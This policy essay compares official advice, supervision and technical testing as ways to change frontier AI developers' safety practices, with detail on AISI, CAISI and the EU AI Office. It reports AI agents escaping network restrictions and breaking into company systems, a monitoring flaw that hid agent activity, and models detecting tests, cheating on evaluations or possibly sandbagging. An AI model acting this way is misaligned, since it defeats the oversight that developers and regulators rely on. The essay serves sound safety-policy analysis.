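# Official advice and technical testing as ways to change the safety practices of frontier AI developers

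## What advice and testing are, and how each could change a company

Public bodies have long tried to make companies more careful with products that can hurt people. Banks, airlines, car makers and medical device makers deal with officials who publish guidance, answer questions, read internal records and sometimes test the product itself. Since 2023, several governments have begun doing the same with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The UK and the US each have a government institute that tests models and publishes guidance. The European Union has an office that can also impose fines.

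Most official efforts to change the safety practices of frontier AI developers are either advice or technical testing, and it is unclear which of the two changes what developers do. This matters because the bodies doing the work are small, and their most skilled staff have to divide their time between writing guidance and attacking models' defences. Direct evidence is scarce because governments have tested AI models for only about three years. Officials have advised and inspected banks and device makers for decades, so much of the analysis of AI developers has to start from those industries.

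### Advice, testing and legal power

Advice means guidance, informal answers and recurring dialogue through which a public body tells a firm what it expects, without examining the product. Technical testing means hands-on examination of a firm's product, records or systems by an outside body, including attempts to make safeguards fail. This definition of testing is broader than everyday usage. It includes an inspector who compares loan files with what the bank reported, because she examines the records directly.

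In banking, advice can be as little as a phone call in which an official tells a risk manager that the bank's lending to property developers looks heavy. If the bank then lends less, without a formal penalty or publicity, the official has used moral suasion, which is influence through a supervisor's expressed views and attention alone. The clearest example of testing is the on-site inspection, in which a dedicated team examines one bank's records and controls in depth and usually gives the bank a list of corrections it has to make. A targeted review is lighter and combines testing with advice. Officials compare practices at several banks from their desks, then send feedback and recommendations.

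The US Food and Drug Administration similarly advises and inspects companies that make medical devices. A company developing an insulin pump can ask the agency questions before applying for permission to sell it, and staff reply in writing or at a meeting. The agency also sends investigators into factories, where they review complaint files and production records and give management a written list of apparent problems.

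A recent example of advice on AI is the draft that accompanied NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, and "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. "Uplift" is the extra help that a model gives a person attempting a task, such as planning a cyberattack. The draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, gives advice on how to test for uplift, which shows how easily advice and testing overlap.

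Technical testing is the main work of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* describes three methods. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model to assess its abilities quickly. In red-teaming, experts on a particular threat work through detailed scenarios with the model. Uplift studies, which resemble drug trials, measure whether AI helps novices or computer science undergraduates carry out potentially harmful tasks. Much of this is pre-deployment testing, done before a model's public release. Some of it tests the model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving harmful help, which include trained refusals, filters on what users send and what the model returns, and account bans.

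Advice and testing are seldom separate in practice. Both are normally part of supervision, in which officials continuously oversee a firm, can demand information and have discretion over what to do with it. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* traces this model to banking, where supervisors can read internal risk assessments, interview staff at any level, evaluate new products before launch and require changes. They can begin with informal guidance and escalate only if necessary. Combining advice with testing is practical because officials who have never seen inside a bank can give it little useful advice, and a bank that has received advice can expect the same officials to come back and check.

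But Wills's proposal for AI supervision also relies on a law that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. In extreme cases, the supervisors could revoke a licence. So when a firm follows a supervisor's friendly suggestion, it is hard to know how much the firm was influenced by the suggestion itself rather than by the supervisor's power.

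Legal power is therefore a third ingredient. It is the ability to compel a company by demanding information, ordering a change, keeping a product off the market or fining its maker. Car safety shows why it needs separate treatment. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how the US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, analyses the data, publishes them and prescribes national standards. If cars then become safer, the manufacturers may have learned something from the crashes, feared that buyers would read the results, or simply obeyed the standard. Only the first is an effect of testing alone, and a study that compares countries with and without the whole programme cannot separate it from the other two.

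### When a firm fixes a flaw it knows about

A simple decision rule shows where each ingredient could act. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not describe how any real company decides. Take a firm that knows of a flaw in its product. Fixing the flaw costs *c*, which covers engineers' time and any delay to the launch. If the firm leaves the flaw alone, there is a chance *p* that somebody discovers it, and discovery costs the firm *L* in lost customers, lawsuits and fines. A firm that cares only about its expected costs fixes the flaw when

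*c* < *p* × *L*

Suppose the repair costs £2 million, the chance of discovery is 10%, and the firm would lose £10 million if discovered. The expected loss is £1 million, half the cost of the repair, so the firm does nothing. A lower repair cost, a higher chance of discovery, or a larger loss on discovery could each reverse the decision.

| Situation | *c* | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | Does the firm act? |
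|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside influence | £2m | 10% | £10m | £1m | No |
| Advice makes the repair cheaper | £0.8m | 10% | £10m | £1m | Yes |
| Testing makes discovery likelier | £2m | 50% | £10m | £5m | Yes |
| Legal power makes discovery costlier | £2m | 10% | £30m | £3m | Yes |

Advice could make a problem easier to fix, because officials who have seen how several firms handled it can spare the next firm months of trial and error. Wills expects the early work of AI supervisors to consist of spreading good practice between developers in this way.

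The rule also has thresholds, which affect how to interpret evidence. If the other two numbers stay at their starting values, the firm acts only when the cost falls below £1 million, the chance of discovery rises above 20% or the loss rises above £20 million. Advice that cuts the cost to £1.5 million therefore has no observable effect, and neither does a law that raises the loss to £16 million. Together, though, they lead the firm to act, because the expected loss of £1.6 million exceeds the £1.5 million cost of the repair. A researcher who watched a regulator do both would see a clear effect but couldn't divide it between the advice and the law, since neither would have worked alone.

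Because *p* and *L* multiply, raising one has little effect when the other is close to zero. A £100 million fine for a flaw that outsiders have a 1% chance of finding gives an expected loss of £1 million, and the firm still does nothing. Government AI testing is closer to the reverse case. Ilott and Leung write that AISI never endorses a model's safety and cannot publish all its results, since they often contain sensitive material. A test whose result goes privately to the developer makes it much more likely that someone outside the company knows about a flaw, but the developer may lose very little as a result.

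The table is a simplification. A supervisor's letter can raise *p* as well as lower *c*, if the bank takes it as a sign that inspectors are coming. A tester's report can lower *c*, because it shows the engineers exactly which safeguard broke and how. *L* counts only the firm's own potential losses, so it leaves out harm to others that causes the firm no loss. People inside a company also sometimes fix things because they think they should.

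A more serious limit is that a firm cannot weigh a fine against a repair for a flaw it does not know about. Raising the fine may persuade the firm to search harder, but someone still has to find the flaw. Testing and advice can both help with this. A tester finds the flaw by breaking the product, while an adviser can mention that another company's filters failed when users wrote in a rare language, which prompts the firm's own engineers to check for the same problem. For AI models, finding flaws may matter more than how the firm weighs fines against repairs, because a developer often learns what its model can do only when somebody tries to make the model do it.

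### AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office

The UK government launched AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after the first international AI Safety Summit, and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an additional £120 million in October. Beaumont's *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) says it evaluated 16 models in its first year and had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025. It has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model, so it relies on access that developers grant voluntarily and can withdraw. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relays a Financial Times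 report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. In 2024 the government planned to give the institute a basis in statute. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether it would receive binding regulatory functions, and the minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*). AISI was still a research organisation inside the department when its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) at the end of November.

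Its American counterpart, CAISI, has changed its name twice. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it within NIST. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with the executive order on renaming AI. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) reported on the order's effects at the space agency NASA. Most of the center's published work carries the name CAISI.

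CAISI has much less money than AISI. Members of Congress, in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), put its allocation at $10 million, which the Associated Press estimates is about an eighth of AISI's budget. Other figures are slightly higher. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) starts from $11 million and sets out a request for $28 million in fiscal 2027, while the think tank IFP gives an operating budget of $15 million. In November the Associated Press called the centre "tiny" and reported that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and was informally reporting to a White House office. NIST issued the draft on uplift under the centre's name later that month, so at least its advisory work has continued in public. The powers listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include making voluntary agreements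 with developers and evaluating risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among the companies with agreements that cover testing before release. Unusually for a safety tester, the centre is also tasked with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

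The European Commission created the EU AI Office within its own administration in early 2024, funds it from the EU budget and uses it to apply the AI Act to general-purpose models. The Act's duties for the makers of these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require access to them, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*). It can evaluate models before release, and its fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion would risk up to €300 million. These powers add a lot to *L*. The Office's means of raising *p* are more modest, since the unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according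 to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who saw the period before August from the companies' side because he represents AI providers, calls the Office's approach then "very cooperative" (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

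### Measuring whether an intervention worked

A firm may change after an inspection for reasons unrelated to it. In the same year, the economy may change, a scandal at one bank may frighten the others, or new software may make record-keeping easier. The standard way to deal with this is difference-in-differences, in which the researcher takes the change over time in firms that received the intervention and subtracts the change over the same period in similar firms that did not.

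Suppose, again with invented numbers, that supervisors inspect one group of banks and leave another alone. In the inspected group the average number of control failures falls from 20 to 14. In the other group it falls from 10 to 8. Looking only at the year after the inspection, one would conclude that inspections are harmful, since the inspected banks have 14 failures and the others 8. Looking only at the inspected banks, one would credit the inspectors with removing six failures. Difference-in-differences credits them with four, because the uninspected banks shed two without any help:

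(20 − 14) − (10 − 8) = 4

The answer is right only if the inspected banks would also have shed two without the inspection. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption. They can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years, but they can never observe what the inspected banks would have done without the inspection.

The assumption is hard to believe because supervisors choose banks where they expect trouble. If they chose these banks after an unusually bad year, and 16 failures was nearer the banks' normal level, the number would have dropped to 16 anyway and the inspection removed only two. If the banks were instead getting steadily worse and heading for 25, the inspection removed eleven. The data fit both explanations, and the method gives an estimate of four in either case. This selection problem can make an estimate too high or too low.

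Inspection poses two further difficulties of its own. Inspectors uncover failures that would otherwise go unrecorded, so recorded failures may rise at the banks they visit even as the real number falls. Banks that were not visited may also hear about the inspections and improve their practices, which narrows the gap between the groups and hides part of the effect. The most convincing studies therefore use cases where something other than apparent risk determined which banks were visited, such as a lottery or a size threshold that some banks only just cross.

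The method can hardly be used with frontier developers. There are only a handful of them, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with AISI on tests of their most advanced models within its first year, which leaves no group of similar untested companies to compare them with. The remaining option is to follow single cases and find out what a tester reported, what the developer changed afterwards, and whether it was going to make the change anyway.

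## The view that a continuing supervisory relationship matters most

Some writers on AI policy think frontier developers should deal with the same supervisors year after year, as large banks do. They expect more from officials who keep coming back and know the company well than from any single test or piece of advice. Peter Wills has made the fullest case for this arrangement.

### Wills's argument and its conditions

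Wills expects rigid rules for AI to go out of date quickly. Many of the gravest risks are also speculative, so a legislature writing detailed rules now would have to guess what to forbid. California's SB 1047, for example, would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1, which does better when given more computing power to think about each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

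Developers also know far more about their models than officials do. Wills doesn't think this is a reason for the state to keep out, because governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power and drug safety, where companies often have more expertise than the regulator. Access to a company's records and staff lets supervisors learn the business while they oversee it.

Discretion lets officials act on what they learn and escalate only when they need to. They could also stagger releases, so that safety-critical institutions have time to adapt before a new capability spreads. Wills argues that companies have a reason to be open, because candour can earn them lighter treatment.

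Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), recommends supervision for a fast-moving industry only if three conditions hold: no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets all three.

The claim that nothing else would work is easy to dispute. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registers of frontier models and "regulatory markets", in which companies buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. If a government mainly wants to know who is building the most powerful models, a register would be enough, and supervision would fail Wills's own test. But a register would be much less useful against a developer that let a badly monitored model work freely on the company's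 own research, and Wills's argument depends on such cases.

It is also uncertain whether supervision could achieve the aim. Bank supervisors have widely accepted measures of risk, such as value at risk, an estimate of how much a bank could lose in a bad spell. Nuclear inspectors have estimates of how often a reactor core would suffer damage, but there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. Supporters of supervision fairly take this as a further argument against fixed rules, but the lack of a measure also leaves a supervisor with little to cite when a developer's engineers disagree.

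### Officials who stay

Supervision in Wills's sense could mean two visits a year. In a more demanding version, dedicated continuous supervision, each company has its own team of officials, which receives information from it continuously. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Large banks send officials daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. Officials regularly meet everyone from directors to business specialists, and ask questions such as how a manager became comfortable with a particular decision. They mostly judge whether the bank manages its risks well and leave the risks themselves to its managers, but they examine the data when a report looks inadequate or misleading.

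One argument for supervising AI developers this way is that a company that knows exactly what a test or form will cover can prepare for it and change nothing else. It is harder to prepare for an official who may ask for anything. Danger can also build up between scheduled checks, particularly if a developer is using an unreleased model to help build the next one. A permanent team is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents would do great damage and there are few companies to supervise. Perhaps three to six American companies work at the frontier, fewer than the number of banks with full Federal Reserve teams. The officials would not have to work in the developers' offices. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency permanently stations staff in some banks' offices, but British regulators tend not to.

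Supervision isn't always quick, though. A bank examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks, under procedures that make it hard to treat a small problem lightly. But officials can change their plans quickly. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2026 US regulators paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks to give them time to strengthen their systems against threats that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. A regulator bound to a fixed timetable couldn't have done that. But the banks faced less scrutiny just when the danger had grown, so the pause was sensible only if they used the time well.

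### What a test of the model misses

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argue that the law should cover large developers as organisations instead of particular models or uses. Every model a developer sells could pass every test even if the developer guards a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolishes an internal body set up to prevent such failures. Combining models can also create risks. A highly capable model that lacks information about making biological weapons may become dangerous when it is used with a weaker model that has it.

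They think AI is more like banking than like drugs. A drug seldom becomes riskier because of what its maker does after selling it, so approving the product makes sense, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Their sample law would apply to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development. This spending threshold would also fix a weakness in Wills's proposal, since his example of a computing threshold could miss a model like o1-mini.

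These arguments don't settle who should examine developers' practices. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open options ranging from public disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, Ball has since argued for government-certified auditors who would check each lab against its own published safety framework. Under *The Frontier Act*, a bill in Congress from the office of Rep. Trahan, licensed organisations would similarly assess a very large developer's governance and risk monitoring. Such auditors might see much of what a supervisor sees but have far less freedom to decide how to respond.

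A pilot in March 2026 provides some direct evidence of what inside access adds. As Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction). Changing a single setting caused Anthropic's software to misclassify the agents' activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester who could only send questions to the finished model would have had almost no chance of finding it.

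The pilot is good evidence for access but weaker evidence for supervision. The METR employee had no official powers and found the flaw by hands-on testing, so an official who read reports and attended meetings might not have found it.

A serious incident at OpenAI has the same ambiguity. Between May and July 2026, agents in the company's internal training and security evaluations got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A check at the point of release could not have prevented the harm, because the models were running inside the company. A resident supervisor might have asked about the traffic in May, but OpenAI's own engineers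 knew the systems better than any official would and still missed its significance.

A supervisor's advantage over technical testing is clearer with decisions and incentives. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. They want such decisions to be challenged beforehand by someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on approval. An official with access to records and staff can find out whether that person exists and whether anyone listened to them, which testing a model can't reveal.

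### How much depends on legal power

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators with nearly the same access as its own risk staff, and cited bank supervision as a precedent. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law specialist and dean of law at the University of Wyoming, rejected the comparison in comments to CNBC, relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out managers and in extreme cases close it, while Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. She thought that if the company also picked the evaluators and controlled what they saw, they would look much like an internal compliance department.

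Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, was more hopeful about what evaluators can do without a veto over releases. He told CNBC that they can find risks the developer overlooked and force it to make an informed decision before release.

Parts of Wills's argument hold even for an adviser without legal power. An adviser whom several developers trust could spread good practice among them, which makes problems easier to fix. The adviser could also learn, but only as much as the companies allow. When METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, both of which a supervisor with legal power could have insisted on.

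Under voluntary arrangements, an adviser has no way to escalate. This removes the incentive for developers to be candid, because the adviser has no heavier treatment to spare them in return. Voluntary arrangements also leave out the developers that most need attention. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may expose themselves to legal and reputational trouble by letting evaluators in, while companies that refuse avoid it.

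Wills's case is therefore for dialogue, access and power together, and it applies only partly to a service that just gives advice. How far it applies is an empirical question, and a few studies of banks have tried to separate the effect of supervisors' words from that of their penalties. However, a voluntary arrangement can become binding later. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks before statute made it binding.

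### Capture, discretion and secrecy

Supervisors may come to serve the companies they oversee. An official who hopes for a job at a developer, at several times a government salary, has a reason to be lenient. Others may absorb the outlook of the impressive people they meet every week. Because supervision is mostly confidential, outsiders would struggle to notice either. A Plebe's Site's *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a polemical blog post, blames regulators for missing basic mistakes at Silvergate, Signature and First Republic, three American banks that collapsed in 2023. Julie Andersen Hill, a less polemical source, also says that bank supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses and have often been accused of being too close to the banks.

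Banking has developed some protections. Agencies rotate supervisors between banks at least every five years, examine one question across several banks at once, or divide the work between agencies so that a firm would have to win over more than one. US law bars certain senior examiners from taking paid work with a bank for a year after supervising it. These measures would have drawbacks in AI. Rotation loses some of the familiarity that a dedicated team is meant to build, and with so few frontier developers, a ban on joining them would rule out many of the jobs for which an expert is best qualified. Wills argues that government can counter the pay gap by offering talented people public service and real decision-making power, though a purely advisory body cannot offer that power.

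Discretion can also make officials too harsh, or harsh to the wrong companies. Congress has never specified how safe American supervisors should make banks. It presumably didn't want banks to avoid all risk, since they would then barely lend, so officials have had to decide how much risk to allow. Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025), in a history of American bank supervision, treat this discretion as part of supervision's defining ethos. In AI, the fear is partly about who would hold such discretion. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, opposes a regulator under White House control and prefers independent standards and audits.

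Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two Wharton School professors whose Wall Street Journal commentary prompted the blog post, propose a supervisor that industry fees could fund. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, while its expert staff would be protected from day-to-day politics. This only partly addresses Gadinis's worry, because a president who can dismiss the leaders can still pressure the staff through them.

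American bank regulators are reducing their own discretion. A new rule narrows what examiners may criticise. Travis Hill, chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, defended it as a way to focus oversight without weakening it, Law360 reported in *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands*. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap such limits, warning that they could obstruct oversight of growing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

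Companies have a milder complaint, which Wills concedes, that a developer may not know how to comply when officials judge case by case. Informal guidance helps, since a company normally hears about a concern before any penalty. The remaining uncertainty costs money, and Julie Andersen Hill notes that continuous supervision tends to favour large firms that can absorb the expense. A high spending threshold like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would at least exempt small firms.

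Finally, a supervisor that holds developers' secrets becomes a target for spies. According to the blog post, the US government probably could not protect such material from Chinese hackers or prevent leaks by its own staff. The best solution is to leave the material with the developer. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. AI supervisors could likewise use the developer's computers and take away only notes that the developer has screened. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can be safer than testing from outside, which often means sending access credentials over the internet. Officials would still remember what they had seen, so a supervisor would also need to vet its staff strictly and impose a waiting period before any of them could join a rival developer.

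## The view that independent testing matters most

METR found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring by attacking the software. People who put testing first think this is how outsiders usually learn something a company will act on. AISI has made their case at the greatest length, though it doesn't rank testing above advice and also publishes guidance. Most of its reasons for outside scrutiny are reasons to test the model rather than only talk to its developers.

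### What an outside tester adds

A developer that tests its own model chooses the risks, writes the questions and grades the answers, and it loses money if the result delays the launch. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, gives independence as its first argument for outside testing. Someone with no stake in the launch can check the company's claims and decide which risks to test. This matters even when developers are honest, because engineers with a deadline are likely to stop looking for problems once their own tests find none.

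Developers can't count on safeguards improving by themselves as models become more capable. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared models' scores on a standard benchmark with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Resistance seemed to depend instead on how much effort the developer had put into its defences. Ordinary customers can't see that effort, so a developer that skimps on it may lose nothing until somebody attacks the model.

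If a tester has made the model give a forbidden answer, the company can rerun the attack and watch it work, which also makes the finding much harder for a sceptical engineer to dismiss than a letter of concern. But rerunning the attack shows only that the flaw exists. AISI itself warns that a model's willingness to answer a harmful request doesn't establish that the answer was accurate or that a novice could have used it, so the company can still argue about how much the flaw matters.

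Testing gives engineers specific problems to work on. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes officials and companies using such findings to strengthen safeguards, but the government is describing its own work and doesn't state how many vulnerabilities were fixed.

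Governments also know things about weapons and attackers that companies don't. Judging whether a model's skills are dangerous can require secret information about who might misuse them and how. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies. An adviser often couldn't share such information with a company, but a tester can use it to design the test and tell the company only how the model did. This is probably the best reason for a government to do some of the testing itself instead of leaving it all to non-profits such as METR.

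But government testers have conflicts of interest too. ABC News reports that the US government hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired that person within days, and critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry. The AI Security Institute (AISI) needs developers' permission to test their next models, which gives it a reason not to embarrass them over current ones. Still, it has published unflattering results about a named model. *Updates on AISI's work* includes a finding from September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

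### From choosing a model to testing it again

In its first year, AISI chose to test systems that were likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It uses the computing power that went into training as a rough guide, though it accepts that this could miss a dangerous model.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has to get access to the models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access only after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The terms of access matter too. AISI wants a version of the model without trained refusals, the ability to switch other safeguards on and off, and permission to train the model further on particular tasks. It also wants regular talks with the company's own evaluators and guarantees that the company won't log the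 tests, since logs could help the company prepare for them. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published by AISI, credits Anthropic and OpenAI with sharing non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

AISI tries to do much of the work before it receives a model. Its staff write the tests, the scoring rules and even a draft of the results report in advance, so that reviewers can criticise the methods without the pressure of a launch date.

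In 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) described a pilot system that tests capabilities in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If the scores suggest a worrying jump over earlier models, staff spend another week or two testing the model by hand. The most serious cases get several weeks, with full expert red-teaming and sometimes an uplift study. Raw scores mean little on their own, so AISI compares them with those of human experts. People with relevant PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on its open-ended biology questions, and by 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts.

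Much of the skill in testing lies in getting a model to perform as well as it can. When AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one leading model, its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. A low score can therefore mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

Testers probe safeguards by posing as attackers and trying to extract answers that the company forbids. A successful attack is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Since every tested system failed, the useful measurement is how much work it takes to jailbreak one. AISI compared two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the first using an attack that was already public,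 and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second, which required a new attack.

Testers give their results to the developer, ideally before release. They must tell engineers enough to fix any flaws without revealing their whole method, and in 2024 AISI was still working out how to disclose findings that involve national security. Testers must also decide how much to publish. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a proposal from Canada's AI safety institute that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks.

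After a developer fixes a flaw, someone should attack the model again. The fix may block the reported attack but not close variants of it, which only new attempts would reveal. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the AI Security Institute also advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly after release, because attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks. Product changes, such as adding web search, can call for new capability tests too.

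### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures how much a model could help a malicious user if it had no safeguards. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get that help from the version the company plans to sell. A worrying safeguard result shows the developer which defence to fix. A worrying capability result doesn't identify a flaw to fix, since the same skill is often what customers are paying for, but it may lead the developer to delay a release, restrict who can use the model or build stronger defences.

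Developers need the results of both capability tests and safeguard tests to decide whether a model is fit for release. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a way to combine them, developed with Redwood Research and others. Capability tests and research on likely attackers are used to estimate the harm the model would cause without safeguards. Safeguard tests measure the effort needed to get past the defences, and the method then estimates how many attackers that effort would deter.

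Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without safeguards would enable 100 serious frauds a year and that its developer has set a limit of 20. If the safeguards are so tedious to evade that 90% of would-be fraudsters give up, 10 frauds remain and the developer can release the model. If someone then finds a quicker attack and only half give up, 50 frauds remain, and the developer has to repair the safeguards or restrict access. A weaker model that would enable only 15 frauds could be released without safeguards. The share of people who give up is the least certain number in this calculation, because it depends on human patience and no test of the model can measure it.

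Testers who cannot order developers to act should expect more success with safeguards than with capability results, because fixing one defence often costs less than holding back a product, and the developer can do it without admitting that the product is too dangerous to sell. For capability results, testers need to settle in advance which decision the results will inform. In another proposal summarised by the AI Security Institute, France's national institute for AI evaluation recommends that evaluators with limited resources first establish whose decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

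### What tests can miss

Testers find only the kinds of problem they look for. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen performance vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a poor score in one is weak evidence about the others. It tries to compensate with open-ended exercises, in which an expert gives the model a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and sees how far it gets. Even so, developers know roughly which dangers officials care about most. AISI found that defences had improved most against biological misuse and were often much easier to break in other areas. Outside testing may have prompted the improvement, companies may have strengthened the area they expected others to examine, or they may have considered biology the greatest danger.

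Time also limits testing, because AISI's most thorough tests take several weeks and developers may want to launch sooner. Testers can start on an earlier version of the model, but then they have to establish that it is similar enough to the final one. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, during which a developer could use a new model only for safety testing. Ten days would be enough for AISI's automated tests but not for its most thorough ones. Computing power is also limited. In 2026 AISI found that raising the cap on an AI agent's computing use during a test changed its measured capability, so a low cap can make a model look safer than it is.

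Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. For its 2025 report, AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past test runs for signs that models were underperforming on purpose. It found no model reasoning openly about doing so, but in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. In April 2026, AISI put an agent called OpenClaw into a sealed test environment. The agent identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one human operator, despite the staff's initial countermeasures. In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations.

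Testers can check for deception by reading the records closely or by examining a model's internal activity. Examining internal activity worked well on small models, but was less accurate when AISI tried it on a larger model doing a more complicated task. The possibility of deception casts much more doubt on reassuring results than on alarming ones. If a tester extracts a forbidden answer, the safeguard has failed whether or not the model detected the test. But a poor score on a dangerous task could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that it concealed it.

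Outside testers who see only the finished model also miss dangers inside the company, as in the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues describe three more incidents, at Anthropic, in which models reached the internet from badly configured cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic did not notice at first. The AI Security Institute (AISI) accepts in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself.

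Supporters of testing reply that testers should also work inside developers. AISI has already attacked the internal systems that some companies use to monitor their own models. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside developers continuously, with access to staff and documents, and to publish detailed findings at least every three months. Such testing would closely resemble Wills's supervision without the legal power, and the two camps would disagree mainly about how the people inside should spend their time.

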